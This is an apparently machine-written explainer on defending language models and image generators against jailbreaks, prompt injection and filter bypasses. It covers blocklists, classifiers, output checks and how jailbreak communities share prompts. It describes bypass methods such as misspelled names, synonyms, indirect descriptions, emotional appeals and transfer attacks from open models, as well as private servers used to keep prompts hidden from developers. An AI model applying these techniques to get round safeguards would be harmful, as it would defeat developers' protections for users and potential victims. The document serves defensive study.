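# Blocklists, patches and structural defences against jailbreaks and filter bypasses

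## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the filters meant to stop them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use these models in chatbots, coding tools and agents (models that can also act, for instance by sending email or running programs). Some of what the models can do is dangerous, such as helping someone break into a computer network. Developers therefore forbid certain uses and build safeguards to enforce the ban, but people keep finding ways around the safeguards.

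In a *jailbreak*, a model's own user prompts it in a way that gets past the developer's safeguards. In a *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions make the model act against its user. Developers try to stop both with *filters*, which are checks outside the model that block an input or an output. The simplest filter is a *blocklist* of words, phrases or patterns. Another kind, a *classifier*, is a trained model that scores text as allowed or forbidden. A *bypass* is any input, including a jailbreak, that gets forbidden behaviour past a filter or other safeguard.

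### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a school caterer runs a recipe assistant for its cooks and, because of allergies, forbids it to give recipes containing peanuts. Peanuts stand in here for the malware and pathogens that developers worry about. A cook asks for peanut biscuits anyway.

The message first reaches an input filter. If that filter is a blocklist with "peanut" on it, it stops the request but lets through one for groundnut biscuits. An input filter runs before the model replies, so it can check only the incoming text. Developers choose how much of that text it covers. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A user can therefore trigger a classifier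 without typing anything suspicious.

The system prompt comes next. It contains standing instructions the caterer wrote (be polite, use metric units, no peanuts), and the software puts it in front of every conversation. It checks nothing and works only to the extent that the model follows it.

The model itself is another defence, because its developer has trained it to refuse some requests. It can use the whole conversation and, unlike the blocklist, has learned that a groundnut is a peanut. But because refusal is learned, it can fail when the same request arrives in an unfamiliar form, such as a story in which a baker reads out her recipe. Training can make refusal considerably more reliable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, on a set of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs classifiers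 on the model's internal signals as it generates a response. Kumari reports in *Explained* that these can interrupt the response or stop the model from using a tool.

An output filter checks the model's answer, which is often easier to judge than the question. A recipe that lists 200 grams of peanut butter contains peanuts, however the cook phrased the request. The filter can still miss it if the cook also got the model to disguise the answer. Chatbots usually show text as they produce it, so a filter that blocks an answer halfway through leaves the user with the first half. Anthropic blocks some Fable answers midstream and charges for the part it had already sent.

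Account monitoring covers many conversations over days or weeks, whereas all of these stages deal with only one. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a request until one works. The pattern is visible only when the requests are viewed together. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models, including Fable 5.2, that need safeguards running over a stored window of usage. Monitoring can also affect the earlier stages. When OpenAI rates an account as higher risk, the model refuses that user a broader range of requests. However, much of this work happens after the model has responded, when the user may already have the harmful information.

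*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", security researchers' term for a survey that organises a literature, sorts published defences by where they act: before the model, in the system prompt, in the model's training, during generation and after it. The defences available to a defender depend on their access to the model. A company that rents access to a model over the internet can write a system prompt and filter what goes in and out. Retraining the model or monitoring its internal signals requires access to its inner workings, which usually only the developer has, unless the developer has published them.

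### Two attackers

The cook is attempting a jailbreak. An attacker takes a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse, applies some transformation T to it (a rewording, a translation, a role-play), and sends T(P). Xu and colleagues count the jailbreak as successful if a judge, given the model's answer M(T(P)) and the original request P but not the disguised version, finds that the answer fulfils P. So if the cook asks for the story about the baker and receives one with no quantities in it, the jailbreak has failed, even though the model answered the disguised request.

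*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of prompt injection in which a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. One candidate puts hidden text in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The model reads the CV, follows the text and recommends him. The victim is the recruiter, who is the model's user and did nothing wrong.

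A defence against a jailbreak like the cook's may do nothing against a prompt injection like the candidate's. Safeguards against jailbreaks mostly target forbidden subject matter, and the hidden line in the CV contains none. A classifier trained to catch requests about weapons or hacking would score the line as harmless. Refusal training would not lead the model to decline, since the recruiter's tool is meant to recommend candidates. Account monitoring would track the recruiter rather than the candidate who wrote the line. Defences against prompt injection can likewise fail against jailbreaks. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions it finds in documents, but this will not stop a cook who types her own request, because the assistant is built to answer its user.

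Test results show the same split. The nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It was looking for *universal jailbreaks*, single techniques that unlock most forbidden requests in a domain, with a threshold of three quarters. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet according to figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded against the same model an estimated 27.0% of the time on a set of 1,810 prompt injections from the testing company Gray Swan. The tests differ too much for the two numbers to be compared directly, but a company that read only the first result before giving the model access to its incoming email would have been badly misinformed about the risk.

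Anyone comparing such figures also has to check how each source defines its terms. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* treats the two as distinct vulnerabilities that people often conflate. But OWASP and MITRE, whose catalogues of weaknesses and attacks many security teams use, both classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection, as Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out. OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, which is a jailbreak if the terms are defined by who is attacking. A product that promises protection from prompt injection may therefore cover attacks by users, attacks by third parties, or both.

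### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

The system prompt, the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV are all ordinary text, and the software joins them into one long sequence before the model receives them. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that because system prompts and user inputs have the same form, the model cannot tell them apart by type. The model computes a likely next token (a word or piece of a word) from the whole sequence, adds it, and repeats. This process has no separate parts for executing instructions and storing data. Engineers removed a similar confusion from older technologies. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could interfere with the switch by whistling; in the 1980s a new standard moved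 the signals to a separate channel. Databases suffered from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text never runs as a command. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a fix of this kind, because the model does not distinguish instructions from data. Developers can label the untrusted text and train the model to give it no authority, which works surprisingly well. In its internal tests of instructions planted in third-party content, OpenAI measured a defender success rate of 99.79% per query for GPT-6 Astra, up from 96.23%. But this behaviour is still a tendency learned from examples, so an attacker can keep looking for exceptions.

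### Counting successes and mistakes

Two numbers describe how well a defence does. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. A *false positive* is a harmless request that a filter blocks, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that meet this fate. With invented counts for the recipe assistant:

| | Got through | Stopped | Total | Rate |
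|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts | 10 | 190 | 200 | Attack success rate: 10 / 200 = 5% |
| Harmless requests | 9,950 | 50 | 10,000 | False positive rate: 50 / 10,000 = 0.5% |

Blocking half a percent of harmless requests matters because they vastly outnumber attacks in most real traffic. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. Then a million requests contain 100 attacks. The system stops 95 of them but also blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, so roughly 98 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless.

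A developer can usually make a filter miss fewer attacks by letting it block more legitimate requests, or the reverse. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to catch a broad range of requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the week of the model's launch in June 2026, a filter passed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model. Within days the same question got a normal answer. Passing a question to a weaker model makes a filter's mistakes less harmful, because the user still gets a reply, which she wouldn't if the filter blocked the question outright. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company also considers how much it trusts the user's account, in an effort to block fewer legitimate requests.

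An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 14% over 15 attempts. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally good, so testers measure the cumulative rate directly. On one Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. On Gray Swan's newer public tracker, which also allows 15 attacks, success rates ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open Nvidia model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

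The attack success rate also depends on the rest of the test set-up. In *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models and had three automated judges score the results. They treat every attack success rate as specific to a combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge. Changing any of the other four can change the rate for the same defence. A low rate can also be misleading, because a weak model may fail to carry out a request that the attacker has scrambled, which looks like safety in the results. Some of the defences made the models worse at harmless tasks, and occasionally a defence turned a safe answer into a harmful one.

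### Blocking attacks or limiting the damage

A developer who learns of a new bypass naturally responds with a *patch*, a change to a safeguard meant to stop a known bypass. The developer may add a phrase to the blocklist, retrain the classifier, or train the model to refuse requests disguised that way. Critics call this approach "whack-a-mole", after the arcade game in which hitting one mole does nothing to stop the next from popping up. Is it enough to patch bypasses as they appear, or must developers build the system so that a successful attack does less harm?

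David C sides firmly with the critics on prompt injection. He argues that a filter for known bad phrases is of little use because an attacker can reword them in infinitely many ways, and that developers should assume the model is "inherently confusable". He would put most of the effort into ordinary program code that limits what the system can do once someone has fooled the model. This is a *structural defence*, which limits harm through how the system is built and does not have to recognise the attack. For example, a recruiting tool fooled by a candidate can do less damage if it can only sort CVs than if it can also send job offers. He advises that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

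Blocking has a better record than the nickname suggests, however. In FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200. The tests used basic attacks built from public techniques, so the result is little guide to what a patient expert with new ideas could do, but the safeguards on those two models made jailbreaks too expensive for a large class of attackers. OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks against its new models to check that earlier fixes still work.

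Large developers now do some of both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes *defence in depth*, which means layering several imperfect safeguards so that a single failure is not enough to cause harm. Some of the layers limit the consequences or raise an alarm. How far the second approach can go depends on the attacker. Kumari notes that a jailbroken chatbot may only produce forbidden text, whereas a model connected to databases and company software can do much more. A developer can take away the connected model's permissions, but it is harder to say what the equivalent would be for the chatbot, because the text itself is the harm and a user needs only to read it.

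## Using word lists, and why rewritten prompts get past them

When the text itself is the harm, the obvious defence is to check the text, and a blocklist is the simplest way to do that. Blocklists work well for some jobs, but they do badly at stopping a determined user from getting an idea across to a language model, because they compare words rather than meanings.

### How a filter compares text with a list

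The simplest word filter searches the user's message or the model's answer for exact matches to the terms on a list, and blocks the text if it finds one. Microsoft provides such lists to customers who run models on its Foundry service. Customers can apply a list of up to 10,000 terms to prompts or answers, and a new term takes effect in about five minutes.

Letter-for-letter matching misses "PEANUT" and "pea-nut" if the list contains only "peanut". Developers therefore often normalise the text first by converting it to lower case, removing accents and stray punctuation, and sometimes correcting the spelling. Microsoft's *Text moderation concepts* describes a service that can return a corrected copy of a text, with "lazzy dog" changed to "lazy dog". Developers can also use a *regular expression*, a pattern that can match several strings. The pattern `pea[- ]?nuts?` matches "peanut", "pea-nut",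 "pea nut" and their plurals. Developers often write such patterns after someone reports a bypass.

All of these methods compare letters, whereas similarity matching tries to compare meanings. It uses a text encoder, a model that turns text into a long row of numbers (an embedding), so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, built a filter of this kind for image generators. The operator lists banned concepts. For each concept, the filter computes one embedding for the concept and one for the user's prompt, then measures the cosine distance between them, which is small when the two point in nearly the same direction. If the distance to any concept falls below a chosen threshold, the filter blocks the prompt. The researchers trained the filter on prompts written by a language model, some containing a banned concept and others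 nearly identical but without it, so that the filter would learn to pick out the concept from the rest of the sentence. An operator can add a new concept later without retraining.

Similarity matching gives up one of the main attractions of a plain list, which is that anyone can inspect it. When Microsoft's Content Safety service finds a match, it reports which entry matched and where in the text. If a cook complains that the recipe assistant blocked an innocent question, the caterer can find the entry responsible and delete it, with no knowledge of machine learning. An embedding filter can tell her only that the question came too close to "peanut". (The caterer should keep the details of a match away from users, since they identify the word to change.)

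A plain list is also fast and takes little compute, because comparing strings does not require running a model. Microsoft lets customers stop the analysis at the first match and skip the classifiers. It considers its classifiers sufficient for most moderation and recommends adding lists for terms specific to one business, such as competitors' brand names.

### A hundred thousand ways to ask for biscuits

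Suppose a cook types "suggest easy peanut biscuit recipe", and each of the five words has ten acceptable choices. "Suggest" could be "give" or "write", and "peanut" could be "groundnut", "monkey nut" or "goober". That gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 possible wordings. If the caterer lists 1,000 complete phrases, the list covers 1% of them. Filling one of Microsoft's lists to its limit of 10,000 would cover 10%. Adding a sixth word with ten choices raises the total to a million, so the full list would cover only 1%. In general, a request of k words with s choices for each has sᵏ wordings, so each word the cook adds multiplies the number of phrases the caterer would have to list by s.

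A sensible caterer would list single words rather than whole phrases. The entry "peanut" alone covers 10,000 of the 100,000 wordings, and ten entries, one for each name, cover all of them. A regular expression with five groups of ten words would also cover them all, and would fit within the 1,000 characters that Microsoft allows for one entry in Foundry. The number of wordings is therefore a strong argument against a list that grows by one reported prompt at a time, but a weaker one against a list of well-chosen words.

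The cook can get past even well-chosen words because she doesn't have to name the ingredient at all. She can ask for biscuits made with the main ingredient of satay sauce, or with the spread that Americans eat with jelly. The caterer can't list every such description in advance, but the model understands them easily because it responds to the meaning of a request, not just the wording that the list checks. A more capable model can understand even more requests that the list misses, since it can follow more obscure descriptions and more languages while the list stays the same.

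Liu and colleagues tested an ordinary word list on two sets of image prompts, each half safe and half unsafe. When the unsafe prompts contained the listed words, the list sorted 80.5% of the first set and 89.5% of the second correctly. When a language model replaced those words with synonyms, accuracy fell to 54.9% and 48.2%, which is about chance. The safe prompts were the same in both rounds, so the whole loss came from unsafe prompts that the list now missed. The share of unsafe prompts it caught must have fallen by about 51 percentage points on the first set and 83 on the second. The replacements were plain synonyms, and nobody had tried one wording after another to see which got through.

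### What a broader list blocks

The caterer can respond by adding more and shorter entries. Here are invented counts for a month in which cooks make 200 attempts to get a peanut recipe and 10,000 harmless requests:

| Entries on the list | Attempts stopped (of 200) | Harmless requests blocked (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| "peanut" | 90 | 60 |
| Ten names for peanuts | 150 | 75 |
| The ten names, plus "nut" anywhere in a word | 158 | 2,500 |

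The 60 false positives in the first row are mostly cooks asking for a peanut-free menu, or whether a sauce contains peanuts. The caterer banned peanuts because of allergies, so these are the questions she would most want the assistant to answer. Adding the other nine names is worthwhile, because it stops 60 more attempts and blocks only 15 more harmless requests. Adding "nut" is a bad choice, because it stops only eight more attempts and blocks 2,425 more harmless requests, about 300 for each attempt stopped. Those three letters also occur in "coconut", "nutmeg", "nutrition" and "minute", and "minute" is common in recipes. She could match "nut" only as a whole word, which would allow "minute" but still block "nut-free". The 42 attempts that get past even the longest list don't mention any nut.

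Real lists make the same kind of mistake. *C4* is a huge collection of web pages for training language models. Its creators removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), researchers grouped a random sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

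The mistakes also affected some dialects more than others. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A statistical model assigned the dialects, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is very large. One cause is that the same word can be an insult from one speaker and friendly from another, and a list has no information about who is speaking. The researchers recommended against using blocklists to build datasets from the web.

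### The Microsoft Designer episode

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) reports that Graphika, a company that studies social networks, traced the images to the forum 4chan. Users there had spent weeks holding daily competitions to find words that would get past the filters on popular image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E and Microsoft Designer, a free tool built on the same technology.

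404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* also points to a Telegram channel whose members used Designer to make such images. Designer blocked celebrities' plain names, but Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* describes how users altered the names or described what they wanted indirectly. 404 Media's reporters tested this with a different celebrity. Designer blocked her name as normally written but produced suggestive images of her when they changed how they wrote it.

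In a statement that appears in Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, Microsoft said that it had been unable to reproduce the images with its tools, that its filters for explicit content had been running, and that it had so far found no evidence that anyone had bypassed them. It strengthened its text filtering anyway, "out of an abundance of caution". According to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*, Microsoft's investigation could not confirm that the images on X came from Designer. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024) reported that other outlets were repeating the claim about the Telegram group without confirming it. The source of those images is therefore less certain than many headlines suggested. The weakness in the name filter is better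 established, since the reporters got past it themselves.

The patch worked as Microsoft intended. 404 Media found that the old wordings no longer worked, and B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a user complaining that the names of several celebrities now produced only generic faces. But Neowin reports that members of the Telegram channels looked for other AI services to exploit, and that 4chan users said they had found other ways around the restrictions on Designer. Nobody seems to have verified the 4chan claim, though it fits Graphika's findings. In OODA Loop's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge*, the Graphika analyst Cristina López G. describes a community that enjoyed the challenge and saw each new restriction as another obstacle to "defeat".

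López G. also said that Swift was not the person the 4chan users targeted most often, and that victims could be anyone, including schoolchildren. A name filter protects only the people whose names are on it. VentureBeat reported a similar objection from Neil Turkewitz, a former music industry executive, that Microsoft's changes might still leave less famous people exposed. The keyword filter in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a set of tests for image generators, has 202 terms for political figures and 440 for logos, but only about 20 for each of its categories of violent or sexual content. A developer can look up the names of politicians and brands, but can't list every way to describe a violent scene or the name of every schoolchild.

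X took a blunter approach and blocked every search for the singer's name, which it called a temporary measure. Even fans looking for her concerts got an error message.

Microsoft's next round of changes, in March 2024, produced both kinds of mistake. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had complained publicly that Copilot's image generator made violent and sexual pictures. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports that the company then blocked terms including "pro choice" and "pro life", while requests for violent car crashes still worked. Microsoft acknowledged in the new refusal message that the tool sometimes blocks safe content by mistake. The reporter for Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* asked Copilot for a picture of a car accident in two ways, and it refused one request and granted the other.

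Image generators have improved since then, but their filters still have this weakness. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of plain rewording on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, and between about half and three quarters of their attempts produced restricted images.

### The forbidden word "purple"

A filter can fail because its developer failed to define what is harmful, or because the system fails to enforce a good definition. Real cases mix the two. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition*, separated them by using an unambiguous definition that forbade any answer containing the word "purple", capitalised or not, and allowed all others.

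The researchers took three small open models and wrote 3,552 questions likely to draw out the word, such as what shade a celebrity had dyed her hair. Without a defence, only 11% to 15% of the models' answers left the word out. The researchers then trained the models on pairs of answers, one with the word and one without, to prefer the answer without it. On the test questions, the best version of each model never used the word.

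The trained models avoided the forbidden word every time until the researchers attacked them. With full access to the models, the researchers searched automatically for strings of text that, when added to a question, made a model begin its answer with the forbidden word. Under this attack, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Further training on examples of the attack brought the figure back to 100%, but it fell to between 0% and 8.7% when the researchers ran the search again on the retrained models. An attack tailored to the defence, like this one, is called an *adaptive attack*.

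Defences that acted on the prompt did little better. One rewrote each question before the model saw it, another showed the model examples of refusals, and a third rejected text that looked statistically unnatural. Two of the three stopped nearly all the original attacks. Once the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the best result for any combination of model and defence was 37.5%, and three of the nine scored zero.

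The defence that worked searched the finished answer for "purple" and withheld the answer if it contained the word. No prompt can get past this check, whatever its phrasing or its effect inside the model, because containing the word is exactly what makes an answer forbidden. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) states the general principle that replacing every forbidden output with a known safe one protects against all prompts, provided that the test for forbidden outputs is exact.

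The models were small and are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current commercial model would do. The argument for the output check depends on that exact test, not on the models. In the paper's example, a trained model was asked what red and blue make and replied that the result is a colour intermediate between the two. Under the experiment's rule, this answer is safe, but if the aim had been to keep someone from learning about purple, it would have been a leak, and so would the French word "violet". For malware or weapons, there is no word whose absence makes an answer harmless. Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more effort into defining harmful output, because an attacker can always aim for something harmful that the definition leaves out.

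A poor definition also blocks too much. On a standard reading test, the researchers used a well-known jailbreak benchmark's classifier for harmful answers as an output filter. It rejected 64.3% of a model's answers, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%.

### When a list is the right tool

A word list is the right tool when the word itself is forbidden. A company that doesn't want its assistant to print a competitor's brand name can search the answers for that name, and it loses little if the assistant refers to "the other big cola maker". A list doesn't protect a secret password in the same way, because a user who persuades the model to print it with a space between the letters can close up the gaps. A developer should instead keep the password out of the model's reach. Word matching can't check an image generator's output, since a picture of a person usually contains no words.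 Microsoft's *Addressing AI and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Risks* describes trained classifiers that check the finished output after an input filter has checked the prompt.

A list can also be enough when nobody is trying to get around it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used one to filter stories and essays about AI turning against people out of a model's training data. The researchers labelled 529 documents, 230 of which showed intelligent machines or other non-human beings in conflict with humans, and wrote a list intended to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list also removed technical documents and articles on subjects such as biology and software. Those losses are tolerable when there is plenty of other text and no user is waiting for a reply. The people who wrote the documents also had no reason to disguise them. Because the researchers designed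 the list around those 230 examples, it may catch fewer documents of the same kind elsewhere. The list used to filter C4 did damage even though it faced no attackers either, so a developer needs to read a sample of what a list removes before relying on it.

Even when people are trying to get around a list, it can stop the careless ones with little computation before a classifier checks the rest. The caterer can catch many requests that her list misses in the prompts by searching the answers for the same ten names, since a recipe normally names its ingredients however the cook asked for it. Some of the blocked answers will be recipes marked "contains no peanuts", which she can fix by adding an exception for that phrase.

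## Tracking how bypasses are found and shared

People will look for ways past any filter, and many do so in public. 4chan users had been competing for weeks to get past the filters on Microsoft Designer and other image generators before the Taylor Swift images spread, so a developer who read the forum could have had some warning. Paid testers report other bypasses to the developer, and small groups keep some private so that they continue to work.

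### Four routes to a bypass

Most of the jailbreaks that people post online come from hobbyists who reword a refused request and try again. This takes patience but little technical knowledge, because the model's answer shows immediately whether an attempt has worked. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined a year of these posts and found that 79% of the accounts sharing jailbreaks had shared only one. Commenters often discussed whether the prompt worked at all.

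Developers also pay people to attack their systems, which is called red-teaming. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes two years of red-teaming with most of the leading developers. His team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although finding them took much more effort as safeguards improved. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol with public techniques, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that someone has used one to get help with cyberattacks from that model.

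A third route is automated search, in which a program, often using a second language model, writes many versions of a prompt, scores the model's answers and builds on the versions that came closest to working. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, note that such programs tend to settle on a few similar attacks, and that a later system called Rainbow Teaming rewards variety as well as success. Another kind of search uses the model's internal calculations as a guide. Kim and colleagues used it to make their models write "purple". The prompts it produces tend to look unnatural, so a filter can detect them more easily than a well-written story.

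A search of that second kind needs access to the model's inner workings, which the developers of closed models keep private. The fourth route is to run the search on a small open model and then try the results on a large closed one. This works when the two models share a weakness, perhaps because they learned from similar text. A 2023 paper on universal and transferable attacks made the problem widely known, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, asks whether anyone ever dealt with it. The search runs on the attacker's own computer, so only the finished attempts appear in the closed model developer's logs.

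Evidence is mixed on how well bypasses transfer between models. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the best prompts written for ChatGPT succeeded in 91% of attempts on Google's PaLM 2 and 95% on the open model Vicuna. Gasmi and colleagues tried 71 ways of disguising a prompt on newer models, and only 12 succeeded more than 2% of the time on models from more than one developer. Both studies started from prompts that people had posted, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks that a program has found on an open model.

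### What two studies of online communities found

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat communities that people join by invitation), three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers checked the prompts that users had tagged or described as jailbreaks and counted 1,405 jailbreaks from 803 accounts.

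The researchers then grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families by how similar their text was. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. On average, these small families appeared in two of the sources and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones reached seven sources and lasted 208 days. The researchers think this is because users copy and rework prompts that work, while those that don't work soon disappear.

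A family of prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The family the researchers called "Anarchy" took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. The delay seems deliberate, because people on Discord had asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, where developers might notice them.

Both figures probably understate how long jailbreak prompts exist before a public reader can see them. The count starts when a prompt appears somewhere the researchers could read, which may be long after someone discovered it. Families that never left a private server have no delay to measure, so the average excludes them. The sources of the prompts also changed during the study. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreak prompts each month, and two of the larger families appeared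 only on a site called FlowGPT, where a developer watching only Reddit and Discord would have missed them.

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families. They combined each prompt with 390 forbidden questions and asked every question five times. On average, 69% of attempts succeeded on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days.

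Gasmi and colleagues took a similar approach with much newer models and found far lower success rates. From January to May 2025, their software searched Reddit, Discord, the code-sharing site GitHub, X and security forums for jailbreaks and other attacks. After removing near-duplicates they had 198 prompts:

| Where the prompt was first seen | Prompts | Share of prompts | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
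| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% |
| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% |

The researchers sent every prompt in each of the 71 disguises to nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Overall, 2.0% of attempts succeeded, from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Adding an emotional appeal was the most successful disguise, at 4.9%, compared with 2.7% for a common way of encoding text as letters and digits. This may help explain why people without technical training do well at finding jailbreaks.

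The 2% is a share of attempts, most of which used prompts that a program had altered, but a prompt that works in only one of its 71 altered forms is still a working jailbreak. A further 44.9% of attempts got an answer that was neither a clear refusal nor clearly harmful. The paper's figures also conflict, since a table that sorts the prompts by estimated risk gives success rates of 11.3% and 16.9%. Even at those rates, most attempts failed. Discord's lead is also uncertain, because the researchers chose which places to watch and covered only public forums in English.

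Better-defended models probably account for much of the fall from 69% to 2%, but the studies also chose their prompts differently. Shen and colleagues tested the families that people had copied most, which were likely to be the effective ones, while Gasmi and colleagues tested everything they had collected.

### What a defender should monitor

A developer who relies on public collections of jailbreaks will learn of many attacks weeks or months late. Discord and Reddit give earlier warning, and GitHub is useful for finding more technical attacks. But nobody can read every private server, so the developer's own logs matter more. A group can keep its prompt off Reddit for 142 days, but its members still have to send it to the model to use it. An account that gets many refusals on one subject and then suddenly stops getting them is worth investigating, even if nobody has posted about a new jailbreak.

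People who keep sharing jailbreaks are worth following. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had done so for more than 100 days, sharing an average of nine prompts each. The most active account shared 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those came out. Software can help read the posts, but someone has to check what it collects, because most of the jailbreaks resembled ordinary role-play prompts and are hard to separate from them automatically by meaning.

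Most shared prompts fail on a well-defended model, so a developer should test a new prompt before changing anything. Shared prompts are mostly general wording into which a user can put any question, so the caterer from the earlier example can add her own question about peanuts, send the prompt several times and see whether she gets a recipe. She should also try reworded versions. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. The most effective ones still worked in 48% of attempts, and changing one word in ten raised that to 86%.

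Old jailbreaks are worth keeping too. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and other AI vulnerabilities, runs its whole catalogue against each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last count is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN had finished. 0DIN sells a tool for such testing and so has an interest in the result, but the counts also show Anthropic's safeguards improving quickly. Testers can also combine old techniques, which is how FAR.AI built its successful attacks.

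### Publishing, reporting or withholding

People who discover a jailbreak can report it privately to the developer or make it public. In August 2025, OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models and opened a $500,000 challenge inviting researchers to report new risks in them. According to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had got the models to help with drugs, weapons and malware, instead of submitting his findings privately. Anyone could download GPT-OSS, so OpenAI could not have patched the copies already on other people's computers. A private report would therefore have achieved less than it would for a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

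Publishing a jailbreak immediately pressures the developer to act, alerts customers and governments to the weakness, and gives the finder credit. But attackers can use the jailbreak until the developer fixes it, and other people will produce variations that may survive the fix, as the large families of jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord show. For this reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can get help with weapons and attacks.

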